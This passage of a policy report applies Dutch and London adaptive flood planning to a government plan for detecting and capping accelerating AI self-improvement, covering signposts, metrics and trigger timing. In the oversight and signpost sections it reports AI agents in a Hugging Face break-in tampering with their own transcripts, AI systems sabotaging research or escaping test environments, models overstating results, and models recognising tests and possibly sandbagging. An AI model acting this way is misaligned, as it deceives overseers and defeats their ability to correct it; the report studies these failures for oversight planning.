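Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. Success meant no floods for 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no damage to nature. Their scenarios included sea level rise of 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and a Dutch population of either 12 million or 24 million, compared with 16 million at the time.

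They expected the existing policy to last about 30 years. The table gives their estimates for ten ways to secure the water supply.

| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the lake level vary more flexibly | 2030–2040 | Lowest |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake in droughts | 2040 | Lowest |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | Lowest |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Middle |
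| Let the lake fall by 0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | Middle |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Middle |
| Let the lake fall by 0.8 m and rebuild infrastructure | 2100 | Highest |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Highest |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Highest |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | Middle |

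The planners could have begun with one of the actions that last beyond 2100, but they ruled this out because the country might never need it and could still take it later. Some choices also eliminate others. The lake drains into the sea, so as the sea rises, engineers must either let the lake rise with it or install large pumps. If they choose pumps and keep the lake at its present level, they can no longer store extra fresh water by raising it.

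People who trust government to control nature preferred to manage the lake level, those who put the environment first preferred to change land use, and those who trust markets preferred to develop better crops and more efficient technology. But these routes partly overlapped, and all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

The resulting plan starts with flexible lake levels and more efficient water use. The government would not need to raise the lake by a large amount before about 2080, so for now it only has to keep that possible, for example by restricting what people build on the lake side of the dikes. It would also fund research on hardier crops. When a sluice needs repair, engineers could rebuild it to cope with a higher or lower lake.

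The dates in this plan are not very reliable. The planners had no model fast enough to test whole routes, so they relied on expert judgement and older model results and assumed the climate would change at a steady rate. Newer modelling suggested that the existing policy could meet the once-in-ten-years target for about 50 years instead of 30. An error of 20 years would be serious in a timetable, but it does less harm to a plan in which each action is taken when shortages reach a certain level.

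The Dutch Delta Programme, the national effort to prepare for floods and droughts, included the case in its guide to adaptive planning. This shows that officials found the method useful, but it doesn't show that the method leads to better decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove, since nobody can run a competing plan in the same place at the same time.

### London's plan in practice

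London has had a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. It covers the Thames Barrier and 330 kilometres of other flood defences, which protect 1.42 million people. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), officials check ten indicators every five years and revise the whole plan every ten years. They change the deadlines for raising the defences but keep the required heights the same.

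One tipping point in the plan is an average of 50 closures of the Barrier a year, because closing it more often leaves engineers too little time to maintain it. Closures first exceeded this number in the very wet winter of 2013–14 (Carbon Brief, *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans*, 2014), and London's mayor called for a review. Because the limit is an average, one extreme winter did not oblige the agency to change course.

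The first five-year check, in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), concluded from past measurements that the sea was unlikely to rise much faster than the plan assumed. The ten-year review led to larger changes. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists them:

- The deadline for raising defences upstream of the Barrier moved from 2065 to 2050.
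- The deadline for deciding how to upgrade or replace the Barrier moved from 2050 to 2040.
- The time allowed for planning upgrades downstream rose from five years to between 10 and 15.
- All the options for the Barrier stayed open, although the original plan had favoured two, because their costs and benefits now looked much closer.

The reviews changed decisions, but sea level measurements were only part of the reason. The Environment Agency also credits better climate models. The last two changes came from new economic calculations and from partners who asked for clearer steps. Officials also brought the decision on the Barrier forward to leave enough time for planning and approval, having learned how slow their own process was.

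The new deadlines may already be too late. According to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) ("New Thames Barrier Will Have to Be Built 20 Years Early, Media Report"), unnamed officials told the Financial Times that the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070. Frequent closures have worn it out faster and interfered with repairs. Construction could take up to 30 years, according to Insurance Business' *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. If it takes that long, work on a barrier for 2060 would have to start in 2030, and work on one for 2050 should have started in 2020. The agency has told the Financial Times that it is assessing the options (Greenwich Wire, 2026).

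Changing a deadline also doesn't pay for the work. The IET, an engineering institution, puts the cost of the plan at £16 billion and reports a funding gap.

### A pathway map for the running example

The government in the running example can follow the same steps. Its goal is still to have the safeguards in force before AI progress reaches ten times its December 2026 pace. The map's axis shows the pace of AI progress instead of dates, because forecasters disagree about the dates by decades but may be able to agree on the pace at which a given policy would stop working.

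Suppose officials also want new figures before AI makes another year's worth of progress at the December 2026 rate. Yearly reports are then frequent enough only if progress doesn't speed up. Quarterly reports are enough at up to four times the December 2026 rate, and monthly reports at up to 12 times.

| Policy | Pace at which it stops being adequate | Possible next policies | What those need beforehand |
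|---|---|---|---|
| Companies set the pace | Ten times | Reporting, or a cap if there is still time | A reporting law, a cap law |
| Quarterly reports and emergency plans | Four times | Monthly reports, or a cap | Power to demand reports more often, a cap law, inspectors |
| Monthly reports and emergency plans | Ten times, unless officials have put the safeguards in force | A cap or another emergency measure | Staff, and powers that officials can use at once |
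| Cap, immediate or triggered | No fixed pace, but it fails if companies evade it or foreign rivals catch up | Lifting the cap, or international limits | Working safeguards, verification tools, willing partners |

Drawn as a metro map, the policies would run from today's pace of progress on the far left to ten times that pace on the far right. If companies set the pace, the line runs straight across and ends at ten times today's pace. The reporting line also ends there unless the government uses what it learns to get the safeguards ready. The triggered cap follows the reporting line until the pace doubles, then branches off and holds the pace below ten times today's while officials finish their work. The immediate cap branches off at today's pace. The government can lift either cap once the safeguards are in force, or replace it with limits agreed with other countries.

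The positions of the stations don't depend on the returns to research effort, r, but the travel times do. The next table uses the simplest growth model, with β = 1 and g = 1.1, and measures time from the point when AI does all the research.

| r | Time to twice today's pace | Time to four times | Time to ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | 27 months | 41 months | 49 months |
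| 1.4 | 14 months | 20 months | 25 months |
| 1.8 | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |

Going from today's pace to four times that pace takes five times as long as going from four times to ten times, whatever the value of r. At r = 1.4, a government that switched to monthly reports when the pace reached four times today's would have about four months before it reached ten times. The government could activate an existing cap in that time, but it probably could not write and pass a new one.

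### Moves that close off other moves

Waiting can rule out a later cap. A cap needs a law, an agreed way to measure what it limits, inspectors, and tools for checking that companies obey. If this takes two years to set up, it is too late to switch from a company-set pace to a cap once the pace has doubled, because even at r = 1.2 only 22 months remain. A government that wants the option of a cap therefore has to start preparing while progress still looks fairly ordinary.

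A cap used too early can also make a later one impossible. If only the United States imposed a long cap, it could lose its short lead over China before the acceleration began. It would then have little room to slow down when it most needed to, unless China had agreed to slow down too. International limits preserve the option of a later cap, but they need verification tools that may take years to develop.

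An immediate cap also affects the quantity on the map's axis. If progress stays near today's pace under a cap, officials can't easily tell whether the cap is holding back an acceleration or none would have happened anyway. They need to know this to decide whether to lift the cap. A partial cap might help. For example, officials could let a few closely supervised projects run without limits and compare their progress with the rest, though those projects would carry some of the risk that the cap was meant to prevent.

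Some moves are hard to reverse for legal or technical reasons. A weak national law that barred states from passing stricter ones would remove the option of stricter state laws, which exists today. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

The first actions should keep as many of these routes open as possible. A reporting law could let officials demand monthly figures without asking the legislature again. The government could also start funding verification research and hiring inspectors. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect a fizzle could both support the reports, since each side would expect the figures to prove it right. They would find it harder to agree to pass a cap in advance, because a later government might abuse the power. The legislature could make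 the cap expire unless renewed, but it might then lapse just as progress speeds up.

### How AI differs from rising water

The most obvious difference is speed. At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The Environment Agency published its ten-year monitoring findings in February 2021 and the revised plan 26 months later, in April 2023. At r = 1.4, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace in 25 months.

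The map still works despite this difference because it shows conditions instead of dates, and the government could still prepare early for later policies. But it couldn't rely on reviews every five or ten years, or on a new round of consultation at each switch between policies. It would have to hold most of the debate, and authorise at least the most urgent switch, in advance.

Existing AI rules rarely do this. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examined four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All of them can be changed, but none specifies what information would trigger a change. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a type of AI system to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage on balance, because detailed rules cannot anticipate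 every situation. That is a good argument for leaving regulators some freedom over what companies must report, but a weaker one for leaving the terms of a cap open, since four months may not be long enough to decide from scratch what counts as an emergency.

Unlike the sea, AI companies also react to plans. People in a delta react too. The Dutch plan includes monitoring how farmers adapt and how much water people upstream use, and the population of the area covered by the Thames plan rose by 14% in about a decade. But none of this changes how fast the sea rises. A company that knows a cap will start at twice today's pace might hurry to finish its most important research first, move some of it abroad, or find a way to report a lower figure. If companies reported only two-thirds of the true pace, the reported pace would reach twice today's when the true pace was three times today's. At r =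 1.4, the government would then have about six months, instead of 11, before progress reached ten times today's pace.

This undermines the way the Dutch planners calculated sell-by dates, which was to test each action against scenarios that stayed the same whatever the government did. For AI, analysts would need scenarios that change with the policy, including some in which companies evade the rules. The list of what each policy needs beforehand is still useful, but it probably has to be longer, because inspectors who can check the figures become essential.

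A more serious difference is whether people can recover from a failure. The Dutch standard tolerates a water shortage once in ten years. If planners change policy a little late, farmers may lose a harvest. Haasnoot and colleagues note that a dry year can help by winning public support for expensive measures. A catastrophic flood is far worse, but the survivors can still build higher walls. If people permanently lost control of AI, they could not switch to a stricter policy afterward.

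Planners cannot wait for a policy to miss its main goal before replacing it, but they can learn from much smaller failures. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, helped persuade Amodei that AI should slow down. A sell-by date that is "roughly right" is not good enough if the consequences of being slightly late could be permanent, so the tenfold limit needs to be well below the pace at which control might fail. Nobody knows what that pace is, and the Dutch method offers no way to find out.

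Kolt and colleagues draw on the response to pandemics to argue for acting before the evidence is complete. When a danger spreads quickly, they say, the losses from delay often multiply, while the losses from early action often only add up. Regulators might therefore tighten a safety standard after worrying interim test results, without waiting for the final ones. This argument works well for precautions such as extra tests, but the losses from a long cap could also multiply, because it holds back progress that would have built on itself.

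Water planners also know roughly what their tools can do, because engineers have built dikes for centuries and can calculate how much water a higher one will hold back. No government has ever capped automated AI research, so the map's tipping points for caps are guesses, and a cap might go untested until it is needed. A government could run drills beforehand in which companies pause selected research for a day and inspectors try to confirm that the work has stopped. If the inspectors couldn't tell, officials would know to remove that route from the map, or at least not to depend on it.

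## Choosing signposts of self-improvement

The stations on the government's pathway map are levels of AI progress, so officials need to know how fast AI is progressing to tell where they are on the map. London's planners can check a tide gauge, but AI planners have to rely on test results, staff surveys and company announcements, some of which contradict each other.

### What makes a signpost useful

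A good signpost tests an assumption that the plan depends on. The triggered cap depends on officials noticing when the pace of progress doubles and still having time to act. The number of people who use chatbots is a poor signpost for this plan because it tests neither assumption.

A signpost should also move early. If r, the returns to research effort, is 1.4, the pace takes about 11 months to go from twice to ten times its December 2026 level. If a figure reached officials six months late, more than half of that time would be gone. The measurement also has to be reliable enough that two competent teams would get similar answers. And it should be hard for companies to manipulate, because a high reading may bring them new restrictions.

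It is hard to find a signpost that moves early, closely tracks what the plan depends on, and is visible to outsiders. Test scores move early, but they may rise for years without research getting any faster. The speed of research is closest to what the plan depends on, but changes in it show up late and mostly in records that companies control.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics. (Alan Chan also led the September article on intelligence explosions.)

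| Source of evidence | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks; how these compare with people working alone or with AI; drills that test whether oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the computing power needed for a given level of performance |
| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
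| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of oversight; AI attempts to subvert research |
| Company structure | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power is divided between activities; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do with or without human approval |

The March paper recommends using several metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Companies already have figures on headcount and spending, while tracing defects to the level of oversight takes the most effort.

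Papers differ on how early these metrics move. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls several of them, including test scores, lagging proxies for automation. The March paper treats test scores as a leading indicator of what AI could automate. Both descriptions could be right if a model does well on tests before a company reorganises its research, but after earlier models have changed how the company works.

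### How much of the research AI does

AI's growing share of Anthropic's code was an early sign that the company's way of working was changing. Now that the share is over 80%, it is of little further use as a signpost, because it can rise by less than 20 percentage points.

The volume of code has no such ceiling. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity better than quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, analyzed the eightfold increase on the assumption that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. Every model in the analysis implied that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful, since AI can easily produce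 long-winded code.

The share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision is more relevant to the plan. It was 26% in August, according to Anthropic's September measurements. Suppose AI does its share instantly and people do the other 74% as before. Research would then take 74% as long and go about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 50% it would go twice as fast, at 80% five times and at 90% ten times. The rise from 80% to 90% would therefore matter more than the whole rise from 1% to 50%.

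These figures are rough. AI also speeds up research by helping with work that people lead, while supervision and long experiments slow it down. The percentage also depends on what a company counts as research. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than 60 research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. If companies reported against a fixed list like this, it would be harder for them to improve the figure by changing what they count, but someone would have to update the list as the work changed.

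OpenAI published its own measurements in September, which Chan and colleagues cite as part of the evidence that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. They also find that the indicators companies choose to publish are incomplete and uneven, so a government can't simply compare one company with another.

Surveys of staff are quick and cheap, but they are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that it revealed little about the overall risk. The problems included the sample size, the wording and the lack of finer-grained answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

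Staff may also be answering different questions. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it asked how much more value they created with AI, not how long the same tasks would have taken without it. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have built one otherwise. The time saved would then be a poor measure of the dashboard's value. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research discusses a reported fourfold gain from one of Anthropic's models. Redwood takes this to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

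### What AI can do alone

METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. According to Chan and colleagues' September article, it used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three since 2024.

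This signpost tests whether AI still needs people to break a project into pieces, and outsiders can measure it on any model they can use. But a system that fails half the time isn't ready to do research unsupervised. When the March paper on metrics appeared, the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour and ten minutes.

Measurement gets harder as models improve, because testers have to find tasks that take people days or weeks and pay skilled people to do them for comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and that METR is finding them harder to measure.

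Long tasks with clear answers don't show whether AI can invent anything. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this, which Epoch AI ran in October 2026. AI models had to find a new way of training AI that worked as well as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

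The test measures an ability that full automation would need, and outsiders can run it. But it is only one test with one human method as the target, so the exact percentages don't mean much. It also gets harder to repeat, because newer models may have learned about the target method during training. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

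In another study, AI agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that ordinary benchmarks miss this weakness because they consist of narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result fits Epoch AI's. In both, the models could run experiments but were much worse at deciding what was worth finding out.

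### How fast AI is improving

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a closer measure of the pace plotted on the government's map. They are usually measured by how much less computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score than a year earlier. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so a quarterly report should show a 1.6-fold gain. If the pace doubled, the gain should be 2.5-fold. Officials could probably detect a difference that large if the measurements were consistent.

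Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A reporting rule would therefore have to fix the tests and scores in advance. Because part of the fall in price came from better chips, the rule would also have to require separate figures for the computing power needed to train a model and to run it.

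The most detailed outside measurement of pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment and its method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

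Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to the published estimate. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

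An estimate like this depends on when the acceleration is assumed to have started. In Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the change began with one release and 4.28-fold if it began with the next. The estimate also depends on the mix of tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Anthropic's index with Epoch AI's, which shows a different trend. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and other tasks where AI works independently, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. Todd would pay more attention to Anthropic's index because coding and independent work matter more for self-improvement.

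METR's estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% applies only to the current acceleration. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

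Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Training is only one use of computing power, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. A tenfold rise in labour alone would make progress 3.5 times as fast, and a tenfold rise in computing power alone would make it 2.8 times as fast. He estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the growth in research computing is counted.

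The two figures partly reflect different questions. AI may have been the reason that Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments, in which case someone could reasonably credit AI with those experiments too. But the distinction matters for a government choosing what to cap. If experiments account for much of the acceleration, limiting their computing power should slow progress considerably, even if AI keeps getting better at research.

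### Where the money goes

To estimate r, analysts need data on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, according to Chan and colleagues. The same data would also help show whether a shortage of experiments will limit progress.

The March paper predicts that automation will move computing power towards running AI models inside the company and raise computing's share of research spending. Both changes would be hard to hide from an auditor with access to the accounts, but they can have other causes. Suppose a company spends $20 million on researchers and $80 million on computing. If chip prices rose by 25%, computing's share would rise from 80% to 83% with no change in automation.

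Outsiders can only roughly estimate companies' headcount and use of computing power from public sources, as the conflicting estimates for OpenAI's training runs show. A government would probably need the companies' own accounts to see a change from one quarter to the next.

### Failures of oversight

The government's plan also assumes that people can still notice and correct faults in automated research. This assumption is tested by incidents in which an AI system sabotages an experiment, hides what it did or gets out of its test environment. The attack on Hugging Face is a clear example. The agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which an investigator would rely on.

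A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many went undetected. A company with no monitoring would record none, however many occurred. If AI systems cause 30 incidents in each of two years, and monitoring catches 60% in the first year and 90% in the second, the company will record 18 and then 27. Incidents will appear to have increased, although only detection changed.

The sabotage drills in the March paper address this problem. Staff instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of the company's working environment, then count how often the normal safeguards catch it. The detection rate helps them interpret the number of real incidents. But the copy never quite matches the real environment, and an AI system told to sabotage research may not behave like one that does so on its own.

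Incidents can also come too late to serve as the main signpost. A rise in small failures is a reason to strengthen oversight, but a low number of failures does not show that progress is slow. A well-supervised laboratory could have an excellent safety record and still reach ten times today's pace of progress before the government was ready.

### How the figures can all be true

By late 2026, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code, engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024, and the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But in a test by Epoch AI, AI on its own could reproduce only 15% of the gain from one human invention. Someone might conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun or that it was many years away, depending on whether they looked only at the code or only at the test.

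More automated input does not necessarily speed up output by the same proportion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much faster the researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capabilities improve through better software and through larger training runs. Suppose each used to provide half of the growth. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If software had provided two-thirds of the growth, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

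Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, research labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required increase to perhaps tenfold. On this account, a tenfold increase in what researchers get done only doubles the pace.

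Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate is very uncertain and staff reports are unreliable. If Tadepalli is right that experiments have grown too, the researchers' gain could be much smaller. Even so, large gains in coding are compatible with modest gains in overall progress.

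Epoch AI's result also fits, because its test left people out, whereas Anthropic's researchers can choose the ideas and let AI write the code and run the experiments. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". A company can therefore speed up considerably while still needing its people.

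Officials can learn more by comparing indicators than by looking for the best one. If AI does a growing share of the research but efficiency improves no faster, a bottleneck is probably limiting progress, and a cap would achieve little. If efficiency improves faster while AI's share stays the same, more experiments or better human ideas are more likely causes, and self-improvement may not be under way. The worrying combination is a rising AI share, faster efficiency gains and AI starting to succeed at tests of invention, because people would then be losing their remaining role in the research.

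### How signposts mislead

Some tests stop working because AI gets too good at them, which can make progress look slower when it is speeding up. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so they could not measure further improvement. METR notes that the tests behind its estimate of Anthropic's pace are also increasingly saturated.

High scores can also exaggerate what AI does in practice. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. They gave AI some of Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models met about 65% of the grading criteria. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. None of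 the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

Companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate their figures, because a fast pace may alarm regulators and impress investors. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR published its findings while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

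In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but it left out the uncertainty, which a planner would most want to know.

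Secrecy makes this difficult to correct. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said these confidential details might help its competitors move faster. That concern is reasonable, and publishing research secrets could itself speed up AI, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement on the 80%. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have ended the argument.

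Outside evaluators have their own incentives. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their models for free, needs their permission to return, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities research. An evaluator with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position.

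Companies also delay releasing their best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain the data as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Including the internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. A government that tests only released models will therefore tend to detect an acceleration late.

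The March paper suggests confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the most important case, in which one company progresses much faster than the rest. If four companies progressed at today's pace and a fifth at four times that pace, the average would be 1.6 times today's pace, and a trigger threshold of double would not be reached. At least a few officials would need to see each company's figures.

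AI systems can distort the evidence too. Epoch AI's models overstated their results, so a company that relied on AI-written summaries could overestimate how much useful research AI was doing. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake. This doesn't prove that the models change their behaviour, but a model that did could appear safer than it was or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It makes sense to give more weight to evidence that doesn't come from the model itself, such as computing records, experiments that people repeat and checks by experts who know the answer.

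Finally, an indicator becomes less reliable once rewards or limits depend on it. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines of code they write, which removes one reason to pad it. If a cap depended on the share of research done by AI, companies would have a reason to underreport that share. For example, an engineer could approve every step without reading it, and the company could then classify the work as closely supervised. If the cap depended on test scores, a company could delay testing its best model.

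A government can make deception harder by choosing figures that are difficult to falsify together. A company that describes AI's work as human work would still have to explain why so few researchers were producing so much and why so much computing power went into running AI models. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret and pick projects at random to trace from idea to result. These measures would not catch every case, but a company would have to keep several sets of records consistent with a false account.

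The table matches each signpost to the assumption it tests in the government's plan and to the people who can observe it.

| Signpost | Assumption it tests | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code and research | People still do much of the research, so full automation is some way off | Companies, and auditors who can inspect their records |
| Length of tasks AI completes alone | AI still needs people to organise long projects | Anyone with access to released models; only companies and invited evaluators for internal ones |
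| Success at inventing new methods | People still supply the most important ideas | Independent testers, with the same limit on internal models |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency and combined test scores | The pace of progress is still below double its December 2026 level | Companies; outsiders can make later and rougher estimates |
| Division of spending between staff, experiments and AI labour | A shortage of experiments will, or will not, hold back an acceleration | Companies and auditors; outsiders can estimate parts of it from public sources |
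| Oversight incidents, alongside detection rates in drills | People can still find and correct faults in automated research | Companies and evaluators inside them; the public only if somebody discloses an incident or its effects reach outsiders |

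## Setting triggers early enough to act

A signpost is of little use without a trigger, the reading at which officials should act. The trigger has to come early enough for officials to notice it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Planners find it by working backwards from the condition they want to avoid, which in the running example is AI progress at ten times its December 2026 pace.

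### Working back from the tenfold limit

In the simplest growth model, the time between a trigger pace and the tenfold pace is:

time available = (1/m − 1/10) ÷ (k × g)

Here m is the trigger as a multiple of the December 2026 pace. As before, g is the starting growth rate of AI software and k is β × (r − 1). With β = 1 and g = 1.1, the formula gives these times in months:

| Trigger | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.9 |
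|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times today's pace | 38 | 15 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 times | 31 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 times | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 times | 8 | 3 | 2 |

A government that waits for the pace to double, instead of acting at 1.25 times, loses 43% of its time to act, whatever r is. A faster start also reduces every figure, by about 40% if g is 1.85.

The government then has to fit its policy lag into the time available. The invented figures below illustrate how the months could be used up.

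| Step | Little preparation | Thorough preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The rise shows up in company reports | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Officials check the figures | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Somebody decides | 3 months | 0.5 months |
| Companies comply and inspectors confirm it | 3 months | 0.5 months |
| Total | 12 months | 3 months |

In the first row, reports are quarterly in one case and monthly in the other. Quarterly figures cause more delay than they seem to, because each one is an average and roughly describes the pace in the middle of the quarter. If the pace doubles just after the midpoint, that quarter's figure will still be below two, and officials won't see a higher one until the next quarter ends, four and a half months after the doubling.

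Turning the formula around gives the latest trigger that still works:

latest trigger = 1 ÷ (1/10 + k × g × lag in years)

With a 12-month lag, the latest trigger that leaves time to act is 3.1 times today's pace if r is 1.2, and 1.5 times if r is 1.5. If r is 1.9, it is 0.9 times today's pace, so no trigger based on a rise in the pace would come early enough, and the government would have to act before AI did all the research. With a three-month lag, the latest triggers for the same three values of r are 6.5, 4.2 and 2.9 times today's pace.

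Nobody knows r, so officials have to choose the highest value they want to be ready for. A prepared government that acts at double today's pace would have almost two months to spare even at r = 1.9, while an unprepared one would already be too late at r = 1.5.

These calculations assume that the pace rises smoothly. If full automation produced a sudden jump, then between one report and the next the pace could pass the trigger and cover most of the remaining distance. A second trigger, based on the share of research that AI does, would give some protection because that share rises before automation is complete.

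### False alarms and missed signals

An early trigger depends on detecting a small rise, which is hard to tell from a measurement error. Even METR's detailed assessment of Anthropic left a wide margin of error, and regular reports will probably be less precise.

Suppose about two-thirds of quarterly readings fall between 22% below and 28% above the true pace, which is slightly less precise than METR's estimate. The table shows how often each trigger would mislead officials.

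| Reading that triggers action | False alarm in any one report, if the pace has not changed | At least one false alarm in a year | Missed signal in one report, if the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 19% | 56% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1% | 50% |

A trigger of two misses half of all doublings at first, because a reading of a true doubling is as likely to fall below two as above it. The next report offers another chance to detect the doubling, but at r = 1.9, waiting for that report would use up three of the five months available.

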